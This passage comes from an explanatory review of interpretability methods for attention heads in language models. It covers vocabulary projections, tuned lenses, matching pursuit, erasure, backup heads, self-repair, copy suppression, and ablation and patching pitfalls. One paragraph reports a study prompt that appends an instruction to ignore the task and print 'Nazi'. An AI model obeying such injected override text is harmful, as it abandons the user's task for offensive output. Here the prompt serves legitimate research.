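The researchers tested MAPS on 20 relations in six models. To check whether it was only detecting similarities between the tokens' own vectors, they also ran it on random matrices with the same average and spread as the real weights. In five models, no random matrix counted as implementing a relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 did, compared with 250 of the model's 1,200 real heads.

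They then compared the scores with the heads' outputs on prompts such as "This is a document about England", projecting each output onto the vocabulary and checking whether "London" was near the top. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two measures was 0.85 for countries and capitals. It was weaker where context mattered more. For a word and its last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt.

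These correlations show that a head's weights are a good guide to what it writes, but not that the model uses what it writes, because both measures rely on the same unembedding and neither involves the later layers. To test for use, the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads for each relation, by setting their outputs to zero, and gave the model questions that required the relation. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads, and also tested the model on other tasks with these highest-scoring heads removed. The table gives the model's accuracy in five of these tests.

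| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, country to capital | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.87, 0.87 |
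| Llama 3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95, 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93, 0.92 |

Without the relation heads, Pythia could no longer name any capital in the test, but it did as well as before on other tasks. This is strong evidence that projecting weights can find heads the model uses. The random heads are not a perfect control, because they came from anywhere in the model, while most relation heads are in the middle and upper layers. The results on other tasks make up for much of this, because they were measured with the same relation heads removed.

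However, the test cannot show what any one head contributes, because the researchers removed 75 heads from Pythia 12B as a group. Only 31 heads in the model had passed the threshold for capitals.

Removing heads may not impair a model's performance on a task, even when the relevant relation is readable in both their weights and their outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads' scores for translating English into Spanish had a correlation of 0.81 with what the heads wrote on real prompts, yet the model translated just as well without the 54 highest-scoring heads. Other components may have done the translation all along, or taken it over once the heads were removed. The researchers also removed the heads only at the last position of the prompt, so the heads may have contributed at earlier positions.

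### Splitting a head into directions

Another way to read the weights is singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simpler ones. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) uses it to write a head's effect on an input x as

x W_V W_O = Σ_i (x · u_i) σ_i v_i

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which studies a model of images and text, explains that the head reads along direction u_i and writes along direction v_i, and that σ_i measures how strongly the two are connected. Multiplying v_i by the unembedding gives a word list for each write direction, so a head that does several things can have several lists. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) uses such lists to investigate heads that earlier work had linked to factual recall.

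The lists have no fixed sign, because reversing both u_i and v_i leaves the matrix unchanged, as *Traveling Words* (2023) notes. In the toy model, the direction (3, 1) gives the list "idiot, please, table", and the opposite direction gives "table, please, idiot". The head writes one direction or the other depending on the sign of x · u_i, so it could promote insults on one prompt and suppress them on another. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) therefore interprets the two signs separately.

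Singular vectors are often easy to interpret in some layers but not in others. *Traveling Words* found heads for gender words, for jobs and industries, and for punctuation, but no interpretable pattern in the first layer and only one interpretable head in layer 5. *Information Flow Routes* offers some support for the interpretable readings, because it found that the topics on which certain heads were active matched the words in those heads' lists.

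We also need a reason to expect these directions to correspond to concepts. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, prove that they do under certain conditions, but their proof concerns the query and key matrices and doesn't cover what a head writes.

### Decoders that learn to translate

The logit lens works best if every layer represents information in the same way as the final layer does. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which somewhat favors using the same coordinates throughout, but models do so only partly. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that the logit lens works near the output but often fails in earlier layers, whose representations are not yet in output coordinates.

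Suppose the middle layers of the toy model store politeness in the first number and hostility in the second, and a later layer swaps the two. A middle-layer head that writes (3, 1) is mainly signalling politeness, but the logit lens ranks "idiot" first.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) documented such failures in real models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often gave the current word instead of a plausible next word in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

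Their solution, the tuned lens, adds a learned translation for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

Here h is the residual stream, A is a matrix that converts it to the coordinates of the final layer, and b is a constant vector that approximates what the later layers add on average. Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final predictions. The tuned lens predicts the model's final output much better than the logit lens does.

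In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) trained a separate decoder for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. Each decoder replaces the unembedding and has about 38 million parameters. Together the decoders have about 5.5 billion, over thirty times as many as the model.

Pettyjohn and colleagues reduced the cost with OmniLens, which restricts the translation to

A = I + (α/r) B C

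where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, α is a fixed constant, and B and C are thin matrices that allow changes in at most *r* directions. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and an *r* of 64, each translation needs only about 3 per cent of the usual parameters. Researchers can therefore afford to read many more parts of a large model.

#### Where does the information come from?

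A trained decoder lacks part of the logit lens's appeal, because its translation is no longer the model's own. Suppose a head writes only that the text contains a quarrel, and later layers turn this into an insult. A decoder trained to predict the model's final output can learn that quarrels usually lead to insults, and translate the head's output as "idiot". The word would then come from the decoder, which has learned to do what the later layers do. Pettyjohn and colleagues report a similar concern from other researchers, who observed that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate representations.

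Belrose and colleagues have a partial answer. They trained their tuned lens to match the model's own predictions rather than correct answers, so the training doesn't reward it for learning information the model lacks. They also found that removing a direction with a large influence on the lens tended to have a large effect on the model's output. This makes it less likely that the lens relies on irrelevant information. It doesn't rule out skipping ahead, because a direction can affect the output long before the model has turned it into a particular word. Sakarvadia and colleagues, whose decoders read individual heads, left this kind of causal check to future work.

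Equally good decoders can also produce different words. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained a restricted and an unrestricted lens with the same number of parameters on GPT-2 Small. After 1,000 training steps, the two matched the model's final predictions about equally well, but they agreed on the top word only 79 per cent of the time, averaged across layers. A word list from a trained decoder therefore depends partly on which decoder the researcher trained.

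### Describing many outputs with a few words

*Head Pursuit* keeps the unembedding but changes how to choose the words. The logit lens scores each token separately on a single example. *Head Pursuit* looks for a small set of tokens whose vectors, added together in the right proportions, reproduce the head's outputs on many examples at once. Its algorithm, a form of matching pursuit, works as follows:

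1. Record the head's output on every example. At the start, all of it is unexplained.
2. Take the dot product of each token's vector with the unexplained part of every output, ignore the signs, and add up the results. Choose the token with the largest total.
3. Find the combination of all the tokens chosen so far that comes closest to the original outputs.
4. Subtract this combination from the outputs, and repeat from step 2 with what is left.

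For the toy output (3, 1), the algorithm first chooses "idiot", with a weight of 3, which leaves (0, 1). It can then represent the rest with "please".

The researchers applied this to heads in Mistral 7B, using quiz questions as prompts. They compared the result with the words that the logit lens most often placed in the top five.

| Head and its label in *Head Pursuit* | Matching pursuit | Logit lens |
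|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, head 27, "Politics" | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
| Layer 24, head 20, "Nationality" | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| Layer 25, head 14, "Months" | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |

Matching pursuit gives more varied lists than the logit lens, because once it has chosen a word, similar words account for little of what remains. The two methods can also suggest different labels for the same head. Someone who had only the logit lens's list for the first head would probably have called it a pandemic head.

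To rank heads by a concept, *Head Pursuit* restricts matching pursuit to words from a chosen list and measures what fraction of the variation in each head's output they explain. This worked better than the logit lens in a test with country names. The researchers reversed the sign of the highest-ranked heads' outputs, so that each head subtracted what it would normally add. Reversing 8 or more heads chosen by matching pursuit hurt the model's accuracy more on questions whose answer was a country than on other questions. Reversing heads chosen by their average logit-lens score for country names affected both kinds of question about equally.

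The ranking still has some of the problems of simpler lists. It measures a fraction, so it ignores the size of the output, and a head that writes almost nothing can come first. Because step 2 ignores signs, a head that consistently suppresses insults can rank as highly as one that promotes them.

The same vector can also be written as different combinations of words. In the toy model, (3, 1) is three times "idiot" plus "please", and also four times "idiot" plus "table". Both descriptions are exact, even though "table" had the lowest score in the logit lens. A real vocabulary has many more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so there are always other combinations that give the same vector.

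### What the direct path leaves out

All the methods that use the unembedding unchanged estimate a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logits if no later component responds to it. But later components may use much of what a head writes. Suppose the toy model's stream has a third number to which the unembedding gives zero weight, and the head writes (0.03, 0.01, 5). The word list is still "idiot, please, table", but nearly all of the output is in the third number, where a later head could read it. Real unembeddings may give every direction some weight, but a direction can still affect later components much more than it directly affects the logits.

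This is probably one reason why early heads are hard to interpret. MAPS found patterns in 60 to 96 per cent of heads in the middle and upper layers of the two models it described automatically, but in only 20 to 60 per cent of those in the early and last layers. The paper suggests that early layers compute general-purpose features that the output vocabulary cannot express. MAPS also covers only operations that link one token to another, so it would miss a head that deals with idioms or word position. It does not examine the query and key matrices, so it shows what a head would output for a word but not when the head attends to that word.

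A newer method, the Jacobian lens, tries to include the effects that pass through later layers.

### Common words and chosen words

The logit lens strongly favors some words whatever the prompt is about. Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability it gave each word with the average probability the model gave. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. A head's list can have the same problem. If the head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt, the words closest to that vector will always top its list. Researchers should therefore compare a head's list on hostile prompts with its list on ordinary ones.

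Sakarvadia and colleagues give an example of how much the list can change. They asked GPT-2 Small to correct the grammar of a sentence about apples, and translated the output of head 8 in layer 9. The list was mostly punctuation and common words such as "and", "a" and "in". When they added an instruction to ignore this and print "Nazi", the list included "Holocaust", "Reich" and "Hitler". On another prompt, about the first Black president of the United States, the model wrote that he was a member of the Ku Klux Klan, and the same head's list included "Confederacy". Sakarvadia and colleagues suggest that this could justify investigating the head as a source of racial bias. But the three lists fit a simpler explanation, that the head outputs words related to the prompt's topic.

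Researchers searching for a concept also have to choose the words that stand for it. *Head Pursuit* warns that an incomplete or noisy list can favour the wrong heads. In Google's Gemma 3, some words about feelings are several tokens long, so the search could pick out heads that specialise in writing single letters. The researchers had to restrict the list to single-token words. A list of insults could have the same problem, since unusual slurs are often several tokens long. It could also include words such as "kill" and "stupid", which are common in crime reports and in apologies.

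Even a perfect word list would not show what the head is for. A head that favours a slur might help the model quote someone, or recognise an abusive message by passing the word to a later component that classifies it. It might also help the model refuse, if later components respond to the slur by starting an apology. Suppose the head directly adds 0.5 to the slur's logit, but the later components that react to its output lower that logit by 4. The slur would be at the top of the head's list, but removing the head would make the model more likely to write it.

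## What happens to a head's output before the model answers

A vocabulary projection treats a head's output as if it went straight to the unembedding. But unless the head is in the last layer, other heads and feed-forward blocks read the residual stream first. They may cancel what the head wrote, make up for it if it is missing, or use it for something you couldn't guess from the head's word list.

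### Direct, indirect and total effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow three terms from research on causation to separate these possibilities. Suppose a head writes the vector o. Let L(a, b) be the logit of "idiot" when the head's own contribution to the final stream is a, but every later component responds as if the head had written b. In a normal run, the logit is L(o, o). If a researcher removes the head by setting its output to zero, the logit is L(0, 0). Then:

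total effect = L(o, o) − L(0, 0)

direct effect = L(o, o) − L(0, o)

indirect effect = L(0, o) − L(0, 0)

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

To calculate L(0, o), the researcher subtracts o from the final stream and leaves everything the later components wrote as it was. If w is the token's unembedding vector and the stream's scale s stays fixed, then

direct effect = (o · w) / s

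This is the score "idiot" gets when a researcher projects the head's output onto the vocabulary, using the scale of the complete stream. The formula doesn't include the weights of any later component, so a projection can't measure the indirect effect. A researcher has to change the head's output and rerun the rest of the model to measure the total effect.

Three imaginary heads show how much these effects can differ. The numbers are changes to the logit of "idiot".

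| Case | The head adds | A later head adds | The later head adds, once the head is gone | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 2.0 | −1.8 | 0 | 2.0 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| Backup | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Indirect use | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the erasure case, a later head reads the first head's output and subtracts most of it. Removing the first head also removes what the later head would subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.2. In the backup case, the later head is inactive until the first head is removed, and then supplies 1.5 of the missing 2.0. In the indirect-use case, the first head's word list is unrelated to insults, but its output determines where a later head attends. The later head then copies an insult from that position.

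A researcher who chose heads by their word lists would pick the ones in the erasure and backup cases, even though those heads may contribute almost nothing to the answer. The researcher would also overlook the head with the largest total effect, because its word list is irrelevant.

McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect on the model's top word by projecting the layer's output onto the vocabulary. To measure the total effect, they replaced that output with the layer's output from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because removing a layer can also disrupt whatever depends on it. The two measures were poorly correlated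 outside the late layers.

### Erasure

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in GELU-4L, a model with only four layers. They measured how much of a head's output b was still present in the residual stream a at later points:

projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)

The ratio is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the third layer, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91 per cent of the output.

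The six heads might have written the same thing whatever the earlier head did. To test this, the researchers subtracted the earlier head's output from what the six heads read through their value matrices. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, which shows that most of the erasure was a response to that output.

On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61 per cent of the head's apparent contribution to the gap between the model's top two words. This is less than 91 per cent because a vector and its effect on two particular logits don't necessarily shrink by the same proportion. The erasing heads also write in other directions, which affect the logits too.

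The head's projection was misleading on real prompts. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the projection suggests that this head favours "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers fed the head 300 unrelated passages, its projection hardly changed. The head favours "bottom" whatever the text is about, so it can't have been responding to this prompt in particular. Other heads with large direct effects on the test prompts did depend strongly on the input text.

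### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known example of backup comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 Small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary". The researchers measured the model's preference for it by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary", a difference I will call Mary's lead.

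Three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. In over 95 per cent of tests, the name a head attended to was among the five words that head's output favoured most. Removing all three heads shrank Mary's lead by only 5 per cent, even though they are readable and have large direct effects. Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues named backup name movers, had taken over much of the copying.

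Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this handover in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the name movers reduced the lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been preserving part of the lead.

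Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which is the indirect effect with its sign reversed. Self-repair is positive in both the erasure case above (1.8) and the backup case (1.5), so it doesn't distinguish between them. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether the later component was already subtracting something in the intact model.

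Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models running on ordinary text and found self-repair in many of the later layers. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the logit of the correct word rose after they removed a head that had been promoting that word.

Some of the repair comes from normalisation. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If S is the scale before removal and S′ the scale after it, and no later component responds, then

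change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss without any other component taking over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that normalisation makes up for 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

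Another part comes from neurons in the feed-forward blocks that normally counteract the head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed, as in the erasure case. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. For one late head in Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the instances tested. In a smaller model, the neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt.

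It isn't clear why models repair themselves. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda propose that many heads at different depths can do the same job, and that the first one to do it also outputs a signal that it is done. Without that head, there is no signal, so a later head does the job. The backups begin copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which supports this explanation. Induction heads don't seem to be repaired, though, so it can't cover every head.

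### Heads that push words down

Two heads in GPT-2 Small work against the correct name. They attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain what one of them, head 7 in layer 10, does on ordinary text:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
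3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

For about 85 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary, when this head attends to a word, that word is among the ten it suppresses most. To find out how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism explains, the researchers deleted everything else the head does. The mechanism alone preserved 77 per cent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

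Copy suppression also causes self-repair. If the name movers are gone, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the two suppressing heads subtract less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair in the name task to these two heads. The backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers are gone than when the name movers are already copying it.

A head like this could easily confuse someone looking for toxic heads. In a quarrel where the model is about to repeat "idiot", the head would attend to that word and lower the probability of repeating it. Its output would be closely related to insults, even though it would make them less likely.

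*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* shows how a plausible label can be wrong for this reason. Earlier researchers had credited certain heads with recalling facts, because these heads helped the model answer correctly despite false statements in the prompt. Each test prompt contains a false statement, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, followed by a request for the correct fact. Multiplying two heads' attention to the false word by ten raised GPT-2's correct answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. But when the prompts contained the true statement instead, the same change reduced correct answers to below 70 per cent. The heads were suppressing whatever the model was about to copy, whether it was true or false.

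A negative score in a projection is weak evidence that a component specialises in suppression. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) added up the contributions that pushed down a word the model had considered and rejected, and found that the balance of negative and positive contributions was about the same as for a competing word or a random one. Thousands of components push every word down in every context. McDougall and colleagues' conclusion is more secure because they also showed what triggers the head and tested it over a wide range of text.

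### Heads that tell other heads where to look

The name movers in GPT-2 Small rely on four "S-inhibition" heads in earlier layers to direct their attention to "Mary" and away from "John". S stands for the subject of the sentence, John. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and write information that enters the name movers' queries, which help determine where the name movers attend. The heads with large direct effects on the answer are all in later layers.

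Wang and colleagues tested the connection with path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output from another prompt, but only along a chosen route to a later component. They took the replacement from sentences with three unrelated names and sent it only into the name movers' queries. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", and the lead of "Mary" over "John" in the model's output shrank.

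The S-inhibition heads send two signals, the name to avoid and the position where it first appeared, and the position matters more. The position signal comes from even earlier heads, which detect that "John" has occurred twice. When the researchers altered the position signal in those earlier heads, Mary's lead fell at least 88 per cent as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the fall was less than 8 per cent as large.

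This resembles the imaginary case of indirect use. The vocabulary has no word for "the fourth token of this sentence", so a word list is a poor way to find a head that writes positions. A head might also help a model insult someone by pointing a later head to an insult earlier in the conversation, while its own word list contains only punctuation.

### Do larger models work this way?

Most of these experiments are early and used small models. GELU-4L has four layers and GPT-2 Small has twelve. Recent work finds similar processes in larger models, but the size and importance of these processes vary.

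*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven families of open models and found evidence of erasure in five, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. In those five, each layer's output tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two output vectors have equal length, the later layer removes about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. That is much less than 91 per cent, but it happens on nearly every token and without any intervention. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match. They didn't find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. They also measured whole layers, so the result doesn't show how much of any one head's output survives.

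Self-repair seems to be weaker in larger models, at least for copying names. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed the heads that retrieve the name in six Pythia models, and compared the models at the point where the lost direct contribution was 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network more than made up for the loss, leaving the correct name slightly further ahead than before. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 logits of the loss remained.

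The main reason was that the larger model had less copy suppression to release. The suppressing heads subtracted about 1.1 logits from the correct name's lead in the intact 410M model and only 0.2 in the 12B model. Other heads also compensated less on balance. But the 12B model still had some backup. In a similar test, holding its 34 main backup heads at their normal outputs increased the damage by about 0.30 logits. The 1B model had one such head. A researcher working on a large model may therefore see less compensation overall, but find it harder to locate.

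Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backup is really separate from erasure. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the answer. Instead of just removing these neurons' signal, they weakened it in steps. The contribution of a later component *r* changed roughly in a straight line:

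E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. Of the 81 later directions tested, written by neurons or parts of heads, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they contributed more to the correct answer as the signal weakened.

The formula fits both of the imaginary cases, so it doesn't establish Ahmad and colleagues' conclusion that self-repair is the release of an opposition that was there all along. For erasure, own_r is 0 and γ_r is −1.8, so the later head subtracts 1.8 in the intact model and nothing once the earlier head is removed. For backup, own_r is 1.5 and γ_r is −1.5, so the later head contributes nothing at first and 1.5 after the removal. The slope is negative in both cases, but the starting point differs. In GPT-2 Small, the documented backups as a group were already adding 0.57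 to Mary's lead before the name movers were removed, so they may have been adding less than they could, but they weren't subtracting. The straight line is better evidence against the idea that a backup stays idle until some threshold and then switches on.

Their experiment also tested whether readable directions affect the model's answers, because they had chosen the directions only for having words about truth or falsehood at the top or bottom of the directions' vocabulary projections. Some of these directions had no effect on the intact model's answers, and others opposed the correct answer. One neuron in Llama 3 8B has "lie", "lies" and "lying" among the words it pushes down most. In the intact model, it slightly hindered correct answers to both true and false statements.

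### When removing a head changes nothing

If a researcher removes a supposedly toxic head and the model writes as many insults as before, the head may have had nothing to do with insults. Alternatively, later heads may have been erasing its output, or a backup component may have taken over its role. Neuroscientists faced a similar problem when monkeys recovered after researchers silenced a brain area.

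In a perfect version of the backup case, the later head supplies the full 2.0 once the earlier one is gone. Removing either head alone leaves the logit unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 2.0. A researcher who tested heads one at a time would wrongly dismiss them both. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

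Their solution is to remove the known heads first and then measure how much more each remaining head matters. In GPT-2 Small, this separated the eight documented backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The strongest standard attribution method they applied to the intact model scored 0.67. Looking for heads that are active together scored 0.93, but removing the heads chosen this way did not match the effect of removing the documented backups as closely. The results for their own method were less decisive in eight other models. The heads it chose were more useful than random ones for completing an explanation of how the model continues repeated sequences, but they beat a stronger set of comparison heads in only five of the eight models.

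Whether a perfectly backed-up head counts as "used" depends on the question. It supplied the 2.0 in the intact run, so it belongs in an explanation of how the model produced that answer. But the answer doesn't depend on that head alone, and anyone trying to prevent insults would have to disable the backup too. Rushing and Nanda raise the same question without answering it. They add that repair is usually incomplete and that a few heads tend to matter far more than the rest, so removal often still identifies the most important ones. Removal is most likely to mislead for borderline heads and for narrow tasks where repair happens to be complete.

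Backup could also explain why Llama 3.1 8B still translated well without its highest-scoring translation heads. To find out, researchers would have to keep those heads switched off and look for others that had become more important.

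## Testing use by changing the component

To test whether a model uses a head's output, researchers change that output, run the rest of the model and measure its behaviour. They can remove the output, replace it with the head's output on another prompt, delete one direction from it, or add one. These interventions support different conclusions, and each can produce a large effect for reasons largely unrelated to the head's normal role.

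### Ablation

Ablation replaces a head's output with something that carries no information about the current prompt. The resulting change in behaviour is the head's total effect, and its size depends on the replacement. The head's output on an input x is the sum of its average over some reference inputs and a deviation from that average:

o_h(x) = μ_h + δ_h(x)

| Ablation | Replacement | What the model loses |
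|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The average and the deviation |
| Mean | μ_h | The deviation only |
| Resample | o_h(x′), from another input x′ | Whatever distinguishes x from x′ |

Suppose a head writes (3, 1) on hostile prompts and (2.8, 1) on all others. Its output hardly depends on hostility, but later layers may rely on the first number being near 3. Zero ablation sets that number to 0 and might ruin all of the model's text, including any insults. Mean ablation changes it by only about 0.1. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) therefore treats a large effect of zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the head under complete removal, not as an estimate of what the head contributes on a particular prompt.

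The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both on the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for school maths problems. Zero ablation reduced performance by about 41 per cent, and mean ablation reduced it by about 36 per cent. Removing five random heads reduced it by about 6 per cent.

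### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it impairs the behaviour. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when researchers remove the other components of the same kind, or if inserting its activity into another run produces the behaviour there. Its effect is *specific* if disturbing it affects this behaviour more than it affects other behaviours, and more than disturbing comparable components would.

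Heads can be necessary as a group even when no single one is. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed four of the 16 heads in a transformer's first layer, and accuracy on the test task fell from 0.843 to 0.151. Removing any one of the four left accuracy between 0.596 and 0.831. Removing four other heads from the same layer did not lower accuracy. The model's loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.1 with either group removed, which is good evidence that the first group's effect on the task was specific and not a result of general damage to the model.

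Sufficiency is harder to interpret. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested a comparison set of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model kept 70 per cent of its accuracy when every other head was set to zero, but removing only the comparison set lowered accuracy by under 6 per cent, so these heads were nearly sufficient but not necessary. Other heads may have been able to do the same job, or removing the other heads may have removed interference. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that such tests are easiest to interpret when components act independently. Because of self-repair, they often don't.

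### How a coding error can select the wrong heads

In GPT-2 Small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The code joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies it by one large matrix, which contains every head's output matrix. The layer adds the resulting 768 numbers to the residual stream.

To remove the first head, a programmer should set the first 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication. Doing this afterwards is an easy mistake, because the list has the same length and the program still runs. But by then every number mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so zeroing the first 64 deletes a little of each head's output and doesn't fully remove any of them.

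Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing research code and compared the faulty version with the correct one on all 144 heads of GPT-2. In the test, GPT-2 was given four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. The effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and none of the five heads that looked most important under one version were in the top five under the other. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, and the top fives again had no heads in common.

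Huang then used the correct version to test whether the top heads mattered. GPT-2 got 99.5 per cent of the copying questions right, so removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing many answers. On a second task, simple addition, it got none right, so accuracy could not fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change on both tasks.

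Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying questions and measured their effects on 100 other copying questions. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which makes the word about a third less likely. The average drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers. None of these sets had as large an average effect as the chosen heads (p = 0.001 for each comparison).

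The evidence that these heads are specific to copying was much weaker. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of correct sums, by about 0.27. The gap between the two effects was 0.139, against an average of 0.011 for random sets, but random sets reached a gap that large fairly often (p = 0.078). When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 questions per task, the gap shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). GPT-2 depends on these heads for copying more than on comparable heads, but it may well need them for text in general. Four of the five are in the first two layers, whose output is available to every later layer.

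The heads selected in DistilGPT2 did pass the specificity test (p = 0.001), so the failure isn't inevitable. Huang used only zero ablation, which could have exaggerated the effects in both models. Addition is also a poor comparison task for a model that can't add, because a change in the log-probability of an answer the model never gives is hard to interpret.

### Moving activity from one prompt to another

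Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give this example:

1. Run the model on prompt A, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the head's output.
2. Run it on prompt B, "The Colosseum is in", but give the head its stored output from A.
3. Measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" to "Paris".

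If M is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", a common score is

(M(B with the patch) − M(B)) / (M(A) − M(B))

The score is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it moves the answer as far as changing the whole prompt would. A high score shows that later layers respond to some difference between the head's outputs on the two prompts, but not which difference. A patch from a hostile prompt into a friendly one could carry over hostility, the topic of the conversation or one particular word.

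#### Four kinds of evidence

Quirke examined how much more a researcher learns by adding patching to other tests. The experiments used versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and questions about arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. There were four tests:

1. *Necessity.* Set a head's output to zero at every position and measure the damage, which is the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. Subtract the largest damage to any other kind of question, to favour heads with a specific effect.
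2. *Decodability.* Train a probe to identify the kind of question, or the operation it asks for, from the heads' outputs.
3. *Same-prompt repair.* Remove the head, then restore its original output at some positions only, and measure what share of the damage disappears.
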